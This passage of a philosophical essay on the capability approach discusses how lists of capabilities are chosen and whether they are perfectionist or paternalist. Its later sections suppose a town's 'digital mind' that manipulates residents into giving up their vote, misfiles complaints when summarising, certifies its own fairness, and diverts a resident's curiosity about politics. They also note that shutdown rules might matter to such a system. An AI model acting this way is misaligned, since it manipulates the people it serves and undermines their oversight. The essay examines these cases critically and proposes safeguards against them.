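Nussbaum thinks the society may simply be wrong. She replies to Sen that some matters are too important to leave to whim or to cultural tradition. If a nation decides that girls do not need an equal education, they are still entitled to one. Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists had good arguments long before most people accepted them. Nussbaum adds that Sen has spent his career denying that people's current preferences settle what they are owed, and that leaving the list to each nation would let those preferences decide after all. (She would not impose the list by force. She thinks its supporters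 should rely on persuasion, except in the case of grave crimes against humanity.)

This reply is not decisive, because Sen judges a claim to a right by whether it could survive "unobstructed discussion" by well-informed people, not by whether a society now accepts it. A government that jails its critics cannot refute a right by pointing out that nobody in the country demands it. Sen also wants people from elsewhere to take part, because outsiders can notice what people used to a local custom overlook. His examples are the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and capital punishment in the United States.

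Applying his test therefore often means judging how a discussion that has not taken place would go if nobody obstructed it. Whoever makes that judgment will probably have to rely on arguments much like Nussbaum's.

### What a fair discussion needs before it starts

Claassen argues in *Making Capability Lists* (2011) that theorists who follow Sen in leaving the list to public discussion must still choose some capabilities by philosophical argument. A vote is hardly fair if some voters cannot get information and others are afraid to speak, so these theorists must say what a fair discussion requires. Their answer will be a set of capabilities, such as being educated, safe and able to speak freely. Leaving the choice of these capabilities to public discussion would be circular, because citizens would already need them for that discussion to be fair. But a theorist who chooses them in advance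 has written a list without public discussion.

Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. Sen could hardly deny this, since he says in a passage Crocker quotes that democracy requires protected liberties, free discussion, uncensored news and an adequate opportunity for each side to present its case.

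Claassen's argument shows that a short list has to come first, but not that philosophers should choose the rest. A town can guarantee schooling, safety and free speech in advance and still let its residents argue about whether play belongs on the list.

Claassen also rejects the charge that philosophers who propose lists bypass democracy. The philosopher he has in mind offers her list as one contribution among many and accepts that only citizens can give it legal force. He thinks offering a list this way respects democracy more than Sen's position does, because philosophers who withhold their conclusions weaken public debate. Such a philosopher may also study surveys and public debates to make up for what she cannot know by herself, though Claassen notes that this may, ironically, attract more political criticism. Something like this happened to Nussbaum when she consulted women in India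 and Jaggar then criticized how she had used what they said.

Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, thinks we don't have to choose between philosophers and the public. In his view, Claassen's side overestimates how much theory is needed to select capabilities, while Sen's side could learn from the problems philosophers raise. Philosophers should therefore look for ways to improve public decisions. For example, they could check whether a consultation has left out the people with most to lose, or whether its conclusions merely reflect what those people have got used to.

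Byskov later proposed that philosophers and the public each draw up a list, then compare the two and try to agree. Neither list has priority, which is fair but can leave a dispute unsettled. In an epidemic, the philosophers might put control over one's own body first while the public puts health first, and a government would have to decide about compulsory testing before the two sides agreed. Byskov accepts that some conflicts will remain.

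### Robeyns's criteria

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns doubts that a single theorist can know enough, or has the authority, to choose for everyone. She also warns that powerful or better-informed people can dominate a public process. In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), she proposed five criteria for anyone who makes a list:

1. Write the list out, discuss it and defend it.
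2. Explain the method that produced it and why that method suits the purpose.
3. Pitch it at the right level of detail for its use. A philosophical discussion can use broader terms than a housing policy can.
4. If the list is for measurement or policy, draw it up in at least two stages. The first is an ideal list, which ignores limits on data and money, and the second is a practical one.
5. Include everything important, and avoid items that merely repeat others.

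Robeyns used these criteria to list 14 capabilities for studying inequality between women and men in Western countries. One is domestic work and unpaid care, and another is control over one's own time. Neither has its own item on Nussbaum's list.

The criteria do not settle what should be on a list. A ruler could meet the first two by openly defending a bad list and a bad method. But the criteria do make mistakes easier to find. The fourth is especially helpful because it lets anyone compare the ideal list with the practical one and ask why something is missing.

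### A British list, from treaties to workshops

In 2007 the Equalities Review, an inquiry set up by the British prime minister, needed a way to measure inequality. An interim report had proposed using capabilities. Of the 46 written responses that discussed the idea, 23 were broadly for it and 23 broadly against. Some critics said the approach lacked substance without a list. Burchardt and Vizard (2007), in *Definition of equality and framework for measurement*, recommended a list and a method for choosing its items.

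They started from the two main United Nations human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. They then looked at other treaties, such as the convention on discrimination against women, and asked experts and campaigners to criticise the draft. They preferred treaties to the opinion of a single expert because many countries had negotiated them, partly through democratic processes. The resulting list had ten domains: staying alive, being safe from violence, health, education, a decent standard of living, worthwhile activities (such as paid work and caring for others), personal and family life, having a say in decisions, being able to express who one is and keep one's self-respect, and fair treatment by the law.

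Each domain contains more specific items. For example, being able to reach green spaces and the natural world comes under standard of living, whereas Nussbaum lists relations with other species separately.

The polling company Ipsos MORI then held workshops and interviews with 99 people. They included members of the general public in London and Edinburgh, as well as teenagers, disabled people, people from ethnic and religious minorities, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people. Participants first said what a person needs in order to flourish, and then saw the draft.

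Much of what the participants suggested was already on the list, but they thought education should include creativity and intellectual fulfilment as well as useful skills. They added self-esteem, personal development and being able to hope for the future, and stressed the value of doing things with other people.

Workshop participants did not support the item on forming and joining trade unions, but Burchardt and Vizard kept it. Workshops could add to or refine the items taken from human rights law, but not remove any. The researchers reasoned that a short exercise with a small group should not cancel a freedom that many countries had recognised.

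*Developing an equality measurement framework* (Burchardt and Vizard, 2009) reports a second round with another 103 people, meant to reach groups the first had missed. The table shows some of the suggestions five of those groups made before they saw the list.

| Group | People | Some of their suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people and carers | 32 | doctors who do not put everything down to age; support for carers; trade union membership |
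| Parents and children | 27 | being able to experiment and explore; pocket money; security and routine |
| Pakistani women who spoke little English | 10 | decent jobs in which they could keep their heads covered; not having to work out of sheer necessity |
| Bangladeshi men | 6 | freedom to do whatever job they wanted; the rule of law |
| Young adults | 4 | contraception; role models; a job they were happy in |

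Participants in the second round raised the trade union item unprompted, although those in the first round had not supported it. If the first workshops had been able to delete it, the later participants would have had to argue for it again.

The Pakistani women's first suggestions were very similar to other groups'. After they read the list, which emphasises each person's freedom, they began to discuss problems at home. They wanted more control over their own spending, a home without violence, and the freedom to do things without asking their husbands or in-laws for permission. Sen could cite this as an example of discussion improving people's understanding. The women were describing their own homes, which they knew far better than the researchers did, and there is a record of what they said both before and after reading the list. These facts help answer a sceptic, who could say that the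 researchers gave the women the idea.

Participants did not always agree. Children said they should not be smacked, while some parents thought it was acceptable if it left no mark. Some elderly people and carers thought gay couples should not show affection on the bus, while others saw nothing wrong with it. Disagreements like these support Burchardt and Vizard's rule, because without it a majority in a workshop could remove a freedom that mainly matters to a minority.

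The samples were too small to represent the British population and left out some groups that the researchers wanted to hear from next, including people with mental health problems and Gypsies and Travellers. Participants may broadly endorse a list that the organisers have just shown them partly out of politeness. They had produced much the same items before seeing the list, which is more impressive. Even then, researchers' own values affect the design of such exercises at every stage, as Burchardt (2014) later acknowledged in *Deliberative research as a tool to make value judgements*. She thinks researchers have to be open about their choices to avoid the charge that the results merely reflect those values.

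*Developing and agreeing a capability list in the British context* compared the list with survey data on what the public values and found broad support for nine of the ten domains. The exception was life. The surveys had not asked about the right to life, so a list based only on existing data could have omitted this domain.

The commission that used the list later proposed merging the list's ten domains into six. According to Engender, a Scottish feminist organisation that responded to the proposal, the commission's reasons included changes in the available data and in its own resources. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Measurement framework for equality and human rights* (2017) replaced the earlier versions. Equally Ours' *EHRC tool* gives the six areas as education, work, living standards, health, justice and personal security, and participation. Family life and self-respect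 can still come under one of these, but they no longer have their own headings. Robeyns's fourth criterion helps here, because if the commission publishes the full list beside the shorter one, readers can see what it left out for lack of data or money.

### Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews

The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit started from Nussbaum's list instead of treaties. For *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed about a hundred people in England and Israel, including disadvantaged people and people who worked with them. They first asked an open question about what matters most in life, then showed interviewees their own categories, which were Nussbaum's ten and a few additions, such as being able to do good to others and to live without breaking the law. Interviewees also said that speaking the local language was important, which philosophers who have always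 spoken it can easily overlook.

Wolff and de-Shalit also asked their interviewees which items mattered most. Life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought ranked highest. A government that cannot do everything at once needs such a ranking, which the British workshops were not designed to provide. However, interviews give people less chance than workshops to hear and answer one another. The Pakistani women might not have said so much about their homes if each had been interviewed alone.

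The British list overlaps a great deal with Wolff and de-Shalit's, although the two had different starting points. This is some evidence in favour of both, but the starting points were not fully independent, because Nussbaum's list already resembled a declaration of human rights.

### When a digital mind helps to run the discussion

Suppose the town's residents are about to review their list of capabilities, and the digital mind that runs the town's services helps to organise the review. It answers residents' questions, writes the background papers and summarises the comments. If it did not want them to have the right to vote, it could spend a year persuading them that local politics is a waste of time. They might then take that right off the list in a properly conducted ballot.

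A digital mind could also get its way without changing what anyone wants. After the British workshops, researchers sorted participants' suggestions under headings and combined them into a final list. They had first recorded every suggestion, even a child's request for chocolate cake. If a digital mind did the sorting, it could file complaints about the council under "customer service", so that political participation never came up. Some residents would also be glad to let it decide. Several of the Bangladeshi men in London said they did not understand enough about politics or technical subjects and that professionals should make major decisions for them.

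By Sen's standard, a ballot held after such a campaign would not justify leaving voting off the list, because the campaign obstructed the discussion. But the residents may not know that, and if the digital mind also judges whether the discussion was fair, it can tell them that the discussion was fair.

If the list is fixed before the digital mind arrives, even as a precaution, whoever writes it could choose items that suit them. A company that runs the town's digital mind might include access to its own services and leave out protection from surveillance. If residents could not amend that list, they would be worse off than with no fixed list.

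The question of who chooses also arises in the United Nations Development Programme's work on AI. Its 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, argued that people's decisions about designing and using AI will shape the future, rather than the technology alone. *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a critique by Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London. Grigera welcomes the rejection of fatalism but objects to the word "we", which suggests that humanity makes these choices together. A worker who loses a job because of an algorithm had no part in choosing it. Grigera also found that the report made AI the grammatical subject about twice a page, with verbs such as "surges" or "promises", but mentioned the companies behind it only in passing, if at all.

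Those companies are few. According to figures in the UN report, one company makes 92% of the chips that train AI, and three providers hold 67% of cloud computing.

Grigera's criticism also applies to the claim that "the public" chose a list. He describes a council officer who used to draft replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones. Citizens who approve a list drafted by a digital mind would be in much the same position. To find out whether they really chose it, an investigator would have to ask who set the agenda, who supplied the information and who could have refused.

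### Remedies for an influenced discussion

Requiring more than a simple majority to delete an item helps protect it, but less so when a persuader can easily reach everyone. If 70 of the town's 100 residents want to keep the vote on the list, a persuader must win over 21 of them to delete it by simple majority, or 37 if deletion takes two-thirds. The higher threshold is a real obstacle for someone who has to knock on doors, but a much smaller one for a system that talks to every resident every day.

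The town could instead put the conditions of discussion beyond the reach of any vote. Germany's constitution similarly forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. In the town, the protected conditions would include schooling, free speech, uncensored news, the right to meet without the digital mind present, and the vote itself. Claassen's argument supports choosing these, because later decisions about the list would not be fair without them. If residents made a bad decision about something else, they could still discover and correct it.

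This leaves play, property and relations with other species without the same protection, because people can hold a fair discussion without some of them. A legal guarantee also doesn't ensure that residents have the capability it is meant to protect. For example, they might have a legal right to read uncensored news and still get all their news from one assistant.

Residents therefore also need independent sources of information. Suppose they consult three assistants about whether to delete an item and follow the majority. Each assistant has a 10% chance of giving bad advice. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But if all three run on the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%. Residents who compared three brands might then wrongly think they had checked the advice. Because so few companies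 supply the chips and computing power, such independence may be hard to find.

People the digital mind has never influenced could provide a better check. Sen's reason for consulting outsiders applies to local persuasion as much as to local custom. A town could ask residents of another town to review any proposed deletion and publish their reasons. This would not work if the same digital mind served both towns.

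A required delay would be easier to adopt. Sweden's parliament must pass a change to the constitution twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule would give the town's residents time to find out who was behind a proposal and to notice what they would lose. The trade union item shows that a few years and a different group of people can change the outcome. But delay works best against panic and passing moods. It would give a system that persuades people gradually more time to do so. Nobody knows how long the delay would have to be, because the experiments with flattering chatbots do not show how long such influence lasts.

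The town could also sensibly bar anyone who owes people a protection from proposing to delete it. Neither the council nor the digital mind could then propose to delete the vote, but both could still report problems, since those who run a service often know best what is not working. The digital mind could get around this rule by persuading a resident to make the proposal. To make that harder, the town could require proposers to disclose what help they had, and require a deletion to win the support of the people who rely on the item most.

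A system could also weaken a list by adding to it. If the town divides its budget equally among ten items, each gets 10%, but that share falls to 5% if the digital mind persuades residents to add ten trivial items, such as a right to a brass button. Additions therefore need some checking too, though less than deletions, because it is easier to remove a trivial item later than to win back a lost right to vote.

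It is probably best to entrench the conditions of discussion and to make other items fairly easy to add but slow to delete, with outsiders reviewing each deletion. A bad item would sometimes stay on the list for years, but this is usually tolerable because nobody has to use a capability they do not want.

### Whether digital minds should have a say

A digital mind could threaten the discussion, but it might also have a stake in it. Nobody has settled whether any digital mind has interests of its own. If one did, there would be a good argument for hearing it, since Sen, like Burchardt and Vizard, wants a list to take account of the people it affects. For example, a rule that residents may switch off any system at any time might matter a great deal to the system.

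People can have a say in a decision without voting on it. In the British exercise, the researchers' list for children included the capability to take part in decisions and to have adults listen to them with respect, but not to vote in elections. A digital mind could likewise give evidence, openly and under its own name, without voting on which capabilities the list protects for human beings.

Votes for digital minds raise a problem that votes for children do not, because digital minds may be easy to copy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If each copy had a vote, a company could win any ballot in the town by running 101 copies. If all the copies shared one vote, the town would have to decide when two copies had become different enough to count separately.

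A digital mind might also express interests other than its own. A company could train it to argue for whatever helped the company, or to say that it wanted nothing. Its stated contentment would then be no better as evidence than the widows' answers near Calcutta. Asking its owner would not solve the problem. When the British researchers asked about smacking, some parents gave a different answer from the children, which the researchers learned only because they had asked both.

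## Justifying the list to people who do not want what it protects

However a society chooses its list, some people will not want everything on it. Suppose the town described earlier has given all its residents the vote, and one of them, Elena, has talked to the town's digital mind every day for two years. She used to attend council meetings. Now she thinks local politics is a waste of a life, and she asks the town to permanently remove her rights to vote, stand for the council and speak at its meetings. She is calm and sincere, she can explain her reasons, and the digital mind has never lied to her.

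If the town refuses because political participation is on the list, Elena can ask why other people's idea of a good life should count for more than hers. She is objecting that the list is perfectionist, meaning that it rests on a judgement about which lives or activities are good. She is also objecting that using the list is paternalist, meaning that it overrides or steers people's choices for their own good.

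The complaints of perfectionism and paternalism can each be true without the other. A council that only declares chess one of the finest human activities is perfectionist but leaves everyone's choices alone. If it makes climbers wear helmets, that is paternalist, but it need not have any opinion on whether climbing is a good way to spend a life. If the town lets Elena stay at home on polling day, it avoids most of the paternalism, but she can still object to its reasons for keeping her on the electoral roll.

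### Nussbaum's political defence

In 1992 Nussbaum offered her list as an account of what makes a life human at all, and called her view "Aristotelian essentialism". *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) describes Nussbaum's move away from this position. By 1998 she was reporting "a major change" and understood the list as part of political liberalism, the view that basic political principles must be acceptable to people with different ideas of the good life.

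Political liberalism in this form comes from Rawls, who thought that free societies will always contain reasonable people who disagree about religion and how to live. He wanted principles of justice that could fit into many systems of belief. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might all support freedom of conscience, each for reasons that the other two reject. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

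Nussbaum thinks her list can win agreement even from people who do not want what it protects. It covers only what a government must secure and leaves the rest of life to people's own beliefs. Its abstract wording allows for local detail. It protects freedom of conscience and speech, so people who dislike the list can say so and live by other ideas. It also requires governments to provide options without requiring anyone to use them.

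Her example of this last feature is the Amish, a Christian group in North America. As she describes them, they believe it is wrong to take part in politics, so a law that made them vote would violate their convictions. But they can still endorse the right to vote as something every citizen of a democracy should have.

The Amish example helps less with Elena, because the Amish reject the functioning of voting, whereas she rejects the capability itself. Nussbaum's best reply to her is that the town keeps her on the roll because it owes every citizen an equal say, without claiming that politics would be good for her. She can accept that as a rule for the town even if she thinks politics is a waste of time.

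Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, doubts that a consensus could cover the whole list. She argues that a politically liberal list would have to be very short, and that Nussbaum's only looks short because each of its ten headings contains several different capabilities. Bodily integrity, for example, includes reproductive choice. For years readers could not tell whether this included a right to abortion. In 2012 Nussbaum and the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon argued that the theory supports legal access to it. Robeyns does not see how people could reach a consensus on abortion when their views on it depend so much on their deepest beliefs.

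A political liberal could answer that the consensus has to include only reasonable people, but it is hard to maintain that everyone who opposes abortion is unreasonable. The vague wording made agreement easier, and much of that agreement disappeared once Nussbaum said what the words meant. Other items probably risk losing agreement in the same way if their wording is made specific. Consensus is more likely on the right to vote than on most items, although people who support it in general may still disagree about whether prisoners or 16-year-olds should have it.

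### Terlazzo on two kinds of respect

Terlazzo's main objection is that Nussbaum changed her account of the list without changing her account of adaptive preferences to match. The objection relies on a distinction between two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. A state shows "primary recognition respect" by letting people live by their own convictions, and "secondary recognition respect" by also treating them as authorities on their own good. The town would deny Elena the primary kind if it forced her to go to the polling station. It would deny her the secondary kind if it let her stay at home but officially declared that a life without politics is less than fully human.

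Private citizens may tell one another that they are wrong about how to live, but Terlazzo thinks states should be more careful because they have obligations to all their citizens. She compares the US Constitution's rule that each state has two senators with the Declaration of Independence's statement that all men are created equal. People who disagree about almost everything can live with the rule about senators, but the statement about equality is a claim to moral truth, which divides citizens into those who have true moral beliefs and those who don't. When a state makes such a claim about what makes a life human, dissenters may find it hard to believe that their own plans are worth carrying out.

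Terlazzo's comparison also shows that this kind of respect has limits, since most of us want a state to affirm that people are equal. She allows that other duties may sometimes outweigh this respect, and mentions Germany's duty after the Second World War to protect people whom neo-Nazis target.

She then argues that Nussbaum's idea of internal capability brings perfectionism back:

1. To have a capability, a person needs the matching internal capability.
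2. For many items, the internal capability includes valuing the thing in question. A man whose upbringing has taught him to think only of himself is, in a meaningful sense, unable to care about others.
3. So a person who sees no value in such an item lacks the capability for it.
4. So nobody can meaningfully decline the item without first accepting that it is valuable.

If this argument applies to politics, Elena has no real choice about staying at home until she agrees that politics is worth something, and the Amish do not have the capability to vote. That is hard to believe. An Amish farmer may be able to read a ballot paper, follow the campaign and get to the polling station, and he declines to vote because he understands what voting is and thinks it wrong. The second step is too strong. A person has to be able to take an option seriously as a possible choice, but she can do that without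 valuing it. The selfish man seems unable to care because he cannot see what caring would be for, whereas Elena went to council meetings for years and knows what they are for.

Terlazzo has a stronger argument against Nussbaum's rule for discounting habitual preferences that conflict with the list. It concerns two women who both believe, after much thought, that it is morally wrong for women to go to school. The first grew up in a family that expected girls to attend, and the second grew up where girls could not. If only deprivation makes a preference adaptive, then only the second woman's belief is adaptive. It remains adaptive even if she later gets an education, reconsiders and still holds it, because on Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, she can lose an adaptive preference only by changing her mind. The state will then treat the first woman, but not the second, as an authority on her own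 good, though they hold the same belief.

Nussbaum could reply that a belief that has survived this much thought is no longer merely habitual, though Terlazzo finds no clear statement of this in Nussbaum's work. A test based on deprivation would also help little in Elena's case. She had the vote during the entire two years in which she stopped wanting it, so by that test her preference is not adaptive, even if the digital mind produced it.

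Terlazzo suggests instead calling a preference adaptive when the person would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's could then help people find what hinders such reflection, without implying that anyone who still disagrees is wrong. Terlazzo's *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) sets requirements for the options a person has but none for which option she prefers. The town might give Elena some months away from the digital mind and a real chance to see what the council does. If she still wanted nothing to do with politics, the town would accept this as her own considered view.

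This is more respectful, because the town would be criticising what it had offered Elena, not her beliefs. But somebody has to decide which circumstances are better and which options are good enough, so the approach still involves value judgements.

### Admitting to perfectionism

Some philosophers think defenders of the capability approach should stop denying that it is perfectionist. Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting a particular conception of the human good. A government that funds schools, clinics and polling stations but not shrines seems to have taken a view of what matters in life. Deneulin treats whether fears of paternalism are justified as a further question.

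The philosopher Richard Arneson has developed an openly perfectionist capability theory, in which what is good for a person does not depend on her attitudes or opinions. On this view, Elena can be wrong about whether politics is good for her, just as she can be wrong about her blood pressure.

An open perfectionist can explain what is on the list more easily than a political liberal can. The perfectionist can say that the list includes voting, rather than choosing between brands of washing powder, because political activity is a more valuable part of life. A political liberal has to defend the same selection using only ideas that people with very different beliefs can share. The perfectionist can also still give the same reasons however much a digital mind changes what people want.

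If a functioning is good for people whether or not they want it, why should a government only provide the option? Elena, who never votes, gets little political life from having the right to vote. The perfectionist can answer that directing one's own life is also good, or that forced participation is worth very little, since a vote cast to avoid a fine is hardly an exercise in self-government. The second answer works for voting and even better for friendship, but not for vaccination, which protects reluctant patients as well as willing ones.

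Nussbaum has insisted that every capability theory of politics must be politically liberal, but Robeyns disagrees. Robeyns thinks Nussbaum assumes that a political theorist is like a mediator who stands above her fellow citizens and must avoid anything controversial. Like Claassen, Robeyns thinks a theorist can instead speak as one citizen among others, and she points out that almost all the political views people hold include some idea of the good life.

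This is a good defence of perfectionist books but a less convincing one of perfectionist laws, which Elena has to live under even if she disagrees with them.

Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* classes Nussbaum as a perfectionist despite her later denials, but calls her perfectionism open and adaptable because she invites people from other cultures to amend the list. The essay compares her view with Claassen's agency-based theory, which is less perfectionist because it lets the state promote only agency. But that theory has trouble explaining why a government may prevent cruelty to animals or the extinction of a species, which have little to do with human agency. Many citizens, including religious ones, want politics to cover more than Claassen allows. So even if Robeyns is right that a consensus requires a short list, shortening the list can lose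 supporters as well as gain them.

### Whether choosing the options is already paternalist

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by saying that nobody has to use the options on her list. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that this does not remove all the paternalism. He thinks capability theorists have two aims that conflict. They want to avoid paternalism, so they emphasise capabilities and let people choose. But they also want to avoid fetishism, which here means valuing a thing for itself when it matters only for what it leads to. Sen accused Rawls of fetishism for caring about goods instead of what goods do for people. By the same reasoning, the option to vote should matter because voting does, so a government that guarantees the option is already favouring a particular activity.

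Carter proposes that capability theorists also value freedom regardless of its content, the "non-specific" value he defended in his earlier book. He holds that only this would remove every trace of paternalism, and that nothing in the capability approach rules it out. The town would then have a reason, independent of any view about politics, to keep Elena's options open. But it would still need another reason to give the vote special protection.

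Whether a guarantee is paternalist depends largely on the reason for it. Suppose elections cost the town €20 per resident, and Elena would rather have the €20 towards a fishing licence. If the town refuses to give her the money because elections are better for her than fishing, it is being paternalist, even though it never makes her vote. But if it refuses because the other residents need elections in which everyone may take part, it is acting for their good, not hers. Carter's charge of paternalism is therefore easier to answer for political rights than for play, which mostly benefits the person who plays.

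### When governments promote functionings too

Nussbaum's defence also has exceptions, because any plausible capability theory will sometimes require governments to ensure that people actually do or are something. The table lists five kinds of case.

| Reason for promoting the functioning | Example | Mainly for whose good? |
|---|---|---|
| The person cannot make the choice | A guardian agrees to dental treatment for a man with severe dementia | His own |
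| Adults make predictable mistakes | A law requires drivers to wear seat belts | The drivers' |
| Many other capabilities depend on it | A council adds fluoride to drinking water, because bad teeth make it harder to eat, speak and find work | The residents' |
| Citizens owe it to one another | A country with generous welfare benefits requires people who receive them to learn a language they can work in | Other citizens' |
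| Equal respect requires it | A labour inspector stops a factory from humiliating its workers, even those who have agreed to it | The workers' and everyone else's |

Robeyns says all capability theorists accept the exception for infants and for people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may need someone to choose for them or help them choose. She also defends the exceptions for predictable mistakes and for what citizens owe one another. She cites evidence from psychology and behavioural economics that adults often harm their own interests through impulse and habit, and concludes that some paternalism, probably modest, fits the capability approach. Nussbaum gives special weight to health because so much else depends on it, and she does not let governments make respect optional.

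Claassen warns that exceptions of this kind can spread until they are no longer exceptional. Nearly every capability depends on health, so a government could cite health to regulate what people eat and when they sleep. The evidence about mistakes could justify even more, especially if a digital mind used it. The town's digital mind could correctly point out that residents choose badly when they are tired or distracted, and offer to take over their decisions, even though it might have caused some of the distraction itself.

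The exception most likely to justify making Elena vote is the one for what citizens owe one another, since residents may all benefit when everybody votes. Australia requires people to vote in national elections and can fine those who don't vote without a valid reason, though it accepts a religious duty to abstain. A town with a similar law would not have to be paternalist, because it could be acting for the sake of the other residents. But Elena, whose objection to politics is not religious, would lose the freedom to stay at home. That freedom is a large part of Nussbaum's argument that people who dislike politics can accept the list.

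### Giving up the vote for good

Elena has asked to give up her vote for life, but she could do less or ask for more. She could keep her vote and not use it. She could waive it for four years by coming off the electoral roll, with the right to return whenever she asks. Or she could ask the town to abolish voting for everyone, because she now thinks politics is as bad for her neighbours as for her. The table gives the likely answers of a political liberal, an open perfectionist and a critic who thinks what matters is satisfying people's informed preferences.

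| Elena's request | Political liberal | Open perfectionist | Preference-based critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to vote | Yes | Yes, but would encourage her to vote | Yes |
| To come off the roll for four years, with a right to return | Yes | Yes, reluctantly | Yes |
| To lose the vote for life | No | No | Yes, if her preference is informed |
| To abolish voting for everyone | No | No | Possibly, if enough people prefer it |

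The political liberal refuses to abolish Elena's vote but does not claim that politics would be good for her. Rawls held that citizens have an interest in being able to revise their ideas of the good life, as well as in living by their current ones. Elena may see things differently in 20 years, and the town will owe her an equal say then too. She is still free to vow privately never to vote, but the law would not hold her to it, just as a liberal state lets nuns leave the convent despite their lifelong vows.

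Her surrender would also affect other people. If 60 of the 100 residents signed away their votes one by one, the other 40 would make the rules for everybody, and the 60 could not vote to change them. Many countries ban the sale of votes partly for this kind of reason, even though the buyer and seller both get what they want.

An open perfectionist will refuse to allow permanent surrender because it would make Elena's life worse. He will tell her so, which at least lets her argue back. But she would lose just as much political activity by staying at home for the rest of her life, and the perfectionist allows that. To explain the difference, he has to value her continuing freedom to choose as well as political activity itself, which brings him closer to the political liberal's position.

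The preference-based critic objects that the town is refusing a request from an adult who knows the facts, and would refuse it even if nobody else would suffer. Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) against letting people sell themselves into slavery gives the town only weak support. He thought we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and that this reason cannot extend to a choice that ends their liberty. Elena's choice would leave her with almost all her other freedoms.

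The critic can also point out that societies already let people permanently give up important capabilities. Sterilisation may end a woman's ability to have children, yet few capability theorists would forbid it. A capability theory therefore can't simply object whenever someone permanently gives up a capability.

Making the surrender permanent brings different benefits in the two cases. A woman who chooses sterilisation usually wants reliable protection from pregnancy without years of contraception. Elena can avoid politics entirely by staying at home, so abolishing her vote would only stop her from changing her mind. If campaigners bother her, or if she feels guilty on polling day, coming off the roll for four years should solve most of the problem.

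The critic also has to find out whether Elena's preference is informed, and her history makes that difficult. Suppose that for two years the digital mind told her about every failure of the council and rarely mentioned a success. Everything it told her was true, and her reasoning from it may be faultless. If the critic gives her the missing facts, she may change her mind. But two years of conversation may instead have changed what she cares about so thoroughly that the facts make no difference to her. A critic who tests preferences only for facts and logic would then have no reason left to refuse.

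A capability standard applies however a preference arose, so the political liberal does not have to find out how Elena came to want what she wants, and the town need not tell anyone that their preferences are defective. This meets Terlazzo's complaint better than Nussbaum's rule about adaptive preferences does. One drawback is that the town will refuse some people whose wish is entirely their own. This drawback is small for voting, since none of them has to vote, but it would be much larger if the town applied the same rule to sterilisation.

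Elena's largest request, to abolish voting for everyone, would take away other people's votes. Both the political liberal and the open perfectionist would let her campaign for abolition, since the list protects her speech, but they would not let the campaign succeed. The preference-based critic's answer depends on how he combines preferences. Suppose 90 residents would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from never having to think about elections again, and the other 10 would each lose 5. A critic who adds these up gets a gain of 90 and a loss of 50, and so would abolish the vote. He could avoid this by letting each person's preferences decide only about her own vote, but that would give every resident a protection that other people's preferences cannot remove.

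The town should probably grant Elena no more than the four-year waiver. A digital mind that persuaded her once could persuade her to renew it every four years, and she might never vote again. But if she changed her mind, she could get her vote back by asking.

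## Protecting how wants are formed and keeping options from being withdrawn

Elena can have her vote back whenever she asks for it, but that protects her only if she could still come to want it and the vote still exists when she does. The digital mind she talks to could make sure that politics never interests her again. Or it might run the town's elections when nobody else knows how, so that she could vote only as long as it kept holding them. In both cases, an inspector using Nussbaum's list might find every item in place.

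### Why practical reason has a special place on the list

Options have value even when people don't use them, but Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, admits that they would be "pointless and idle" if everyone slept through life. If none of the town's 100 residents ever voted, something might well be wrong, but the turnout alone would not show why they didn't vote. They might be content to leave politics to others, or the digital mind might have put them off politics. To tell which, a capability theorist has to look at how the residents came to want what they want.

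The most relevant item on the list is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on one's plans. Nussbaum holds that practical reason and affiliation organise and pervade all the other items. Her example is a well-nourished person who has no part in planning her own diet and health, and whom others look after like an infant. A digital mind that chose Elena's meals, friends and holidays well might make her healthier and happier but leave her very little of her life to direct.

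Shaping someone's wants doesn't always violate practical reason, because nobody forms wants alone. A rule against all influence would prohibit even the ordinary influence of parents, friends and restaurant menus. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that even making a choice can change a person's preferences. People often come to value what they picked more and what they rejected less, especially when they had no strong preference at first.

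Practical reason is a combined capability, so it needs external conditions as well as a person's own skill. A judge may reason perfectly and still reach an unfair verdict if she has heard only the prosecution. Elena is in a similar position if the digital mind has told her about every failure of the council and hardly any of its successes. To find out whether she has the capability, we can ask whether, if she set out to reconsider, she could find a competent defence of the council, talk it over with people the digital mind does not advise, and go to a few meetings. These questions are about her options, not her wants, and they don't require anyone to decide that politics is good for her.

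But perhaps Elena could do all this and never feels like it. Suppose the digital mind watches for signs that she is curious about the council and each time suggests a film she will enjoy more. She can decline the film, so she still has the capability even if she never feels like using it. It would be wrong to treat every good film as an obstacle.

A cinema competes with everyone else for her attention, whereas this system acts whenever she begins to reconsider, responding in whatever way is most likely to end her doubts. This makes it an obstacle to reconsidering, even though it is a pleasant one.

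### Where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation

The table compares five ways of changing what a person wants.

| Method | Example | Can the person examine and resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Education | A school has children argue both sides of a council decision | Poorly at first, but better as the teaching succeeds |
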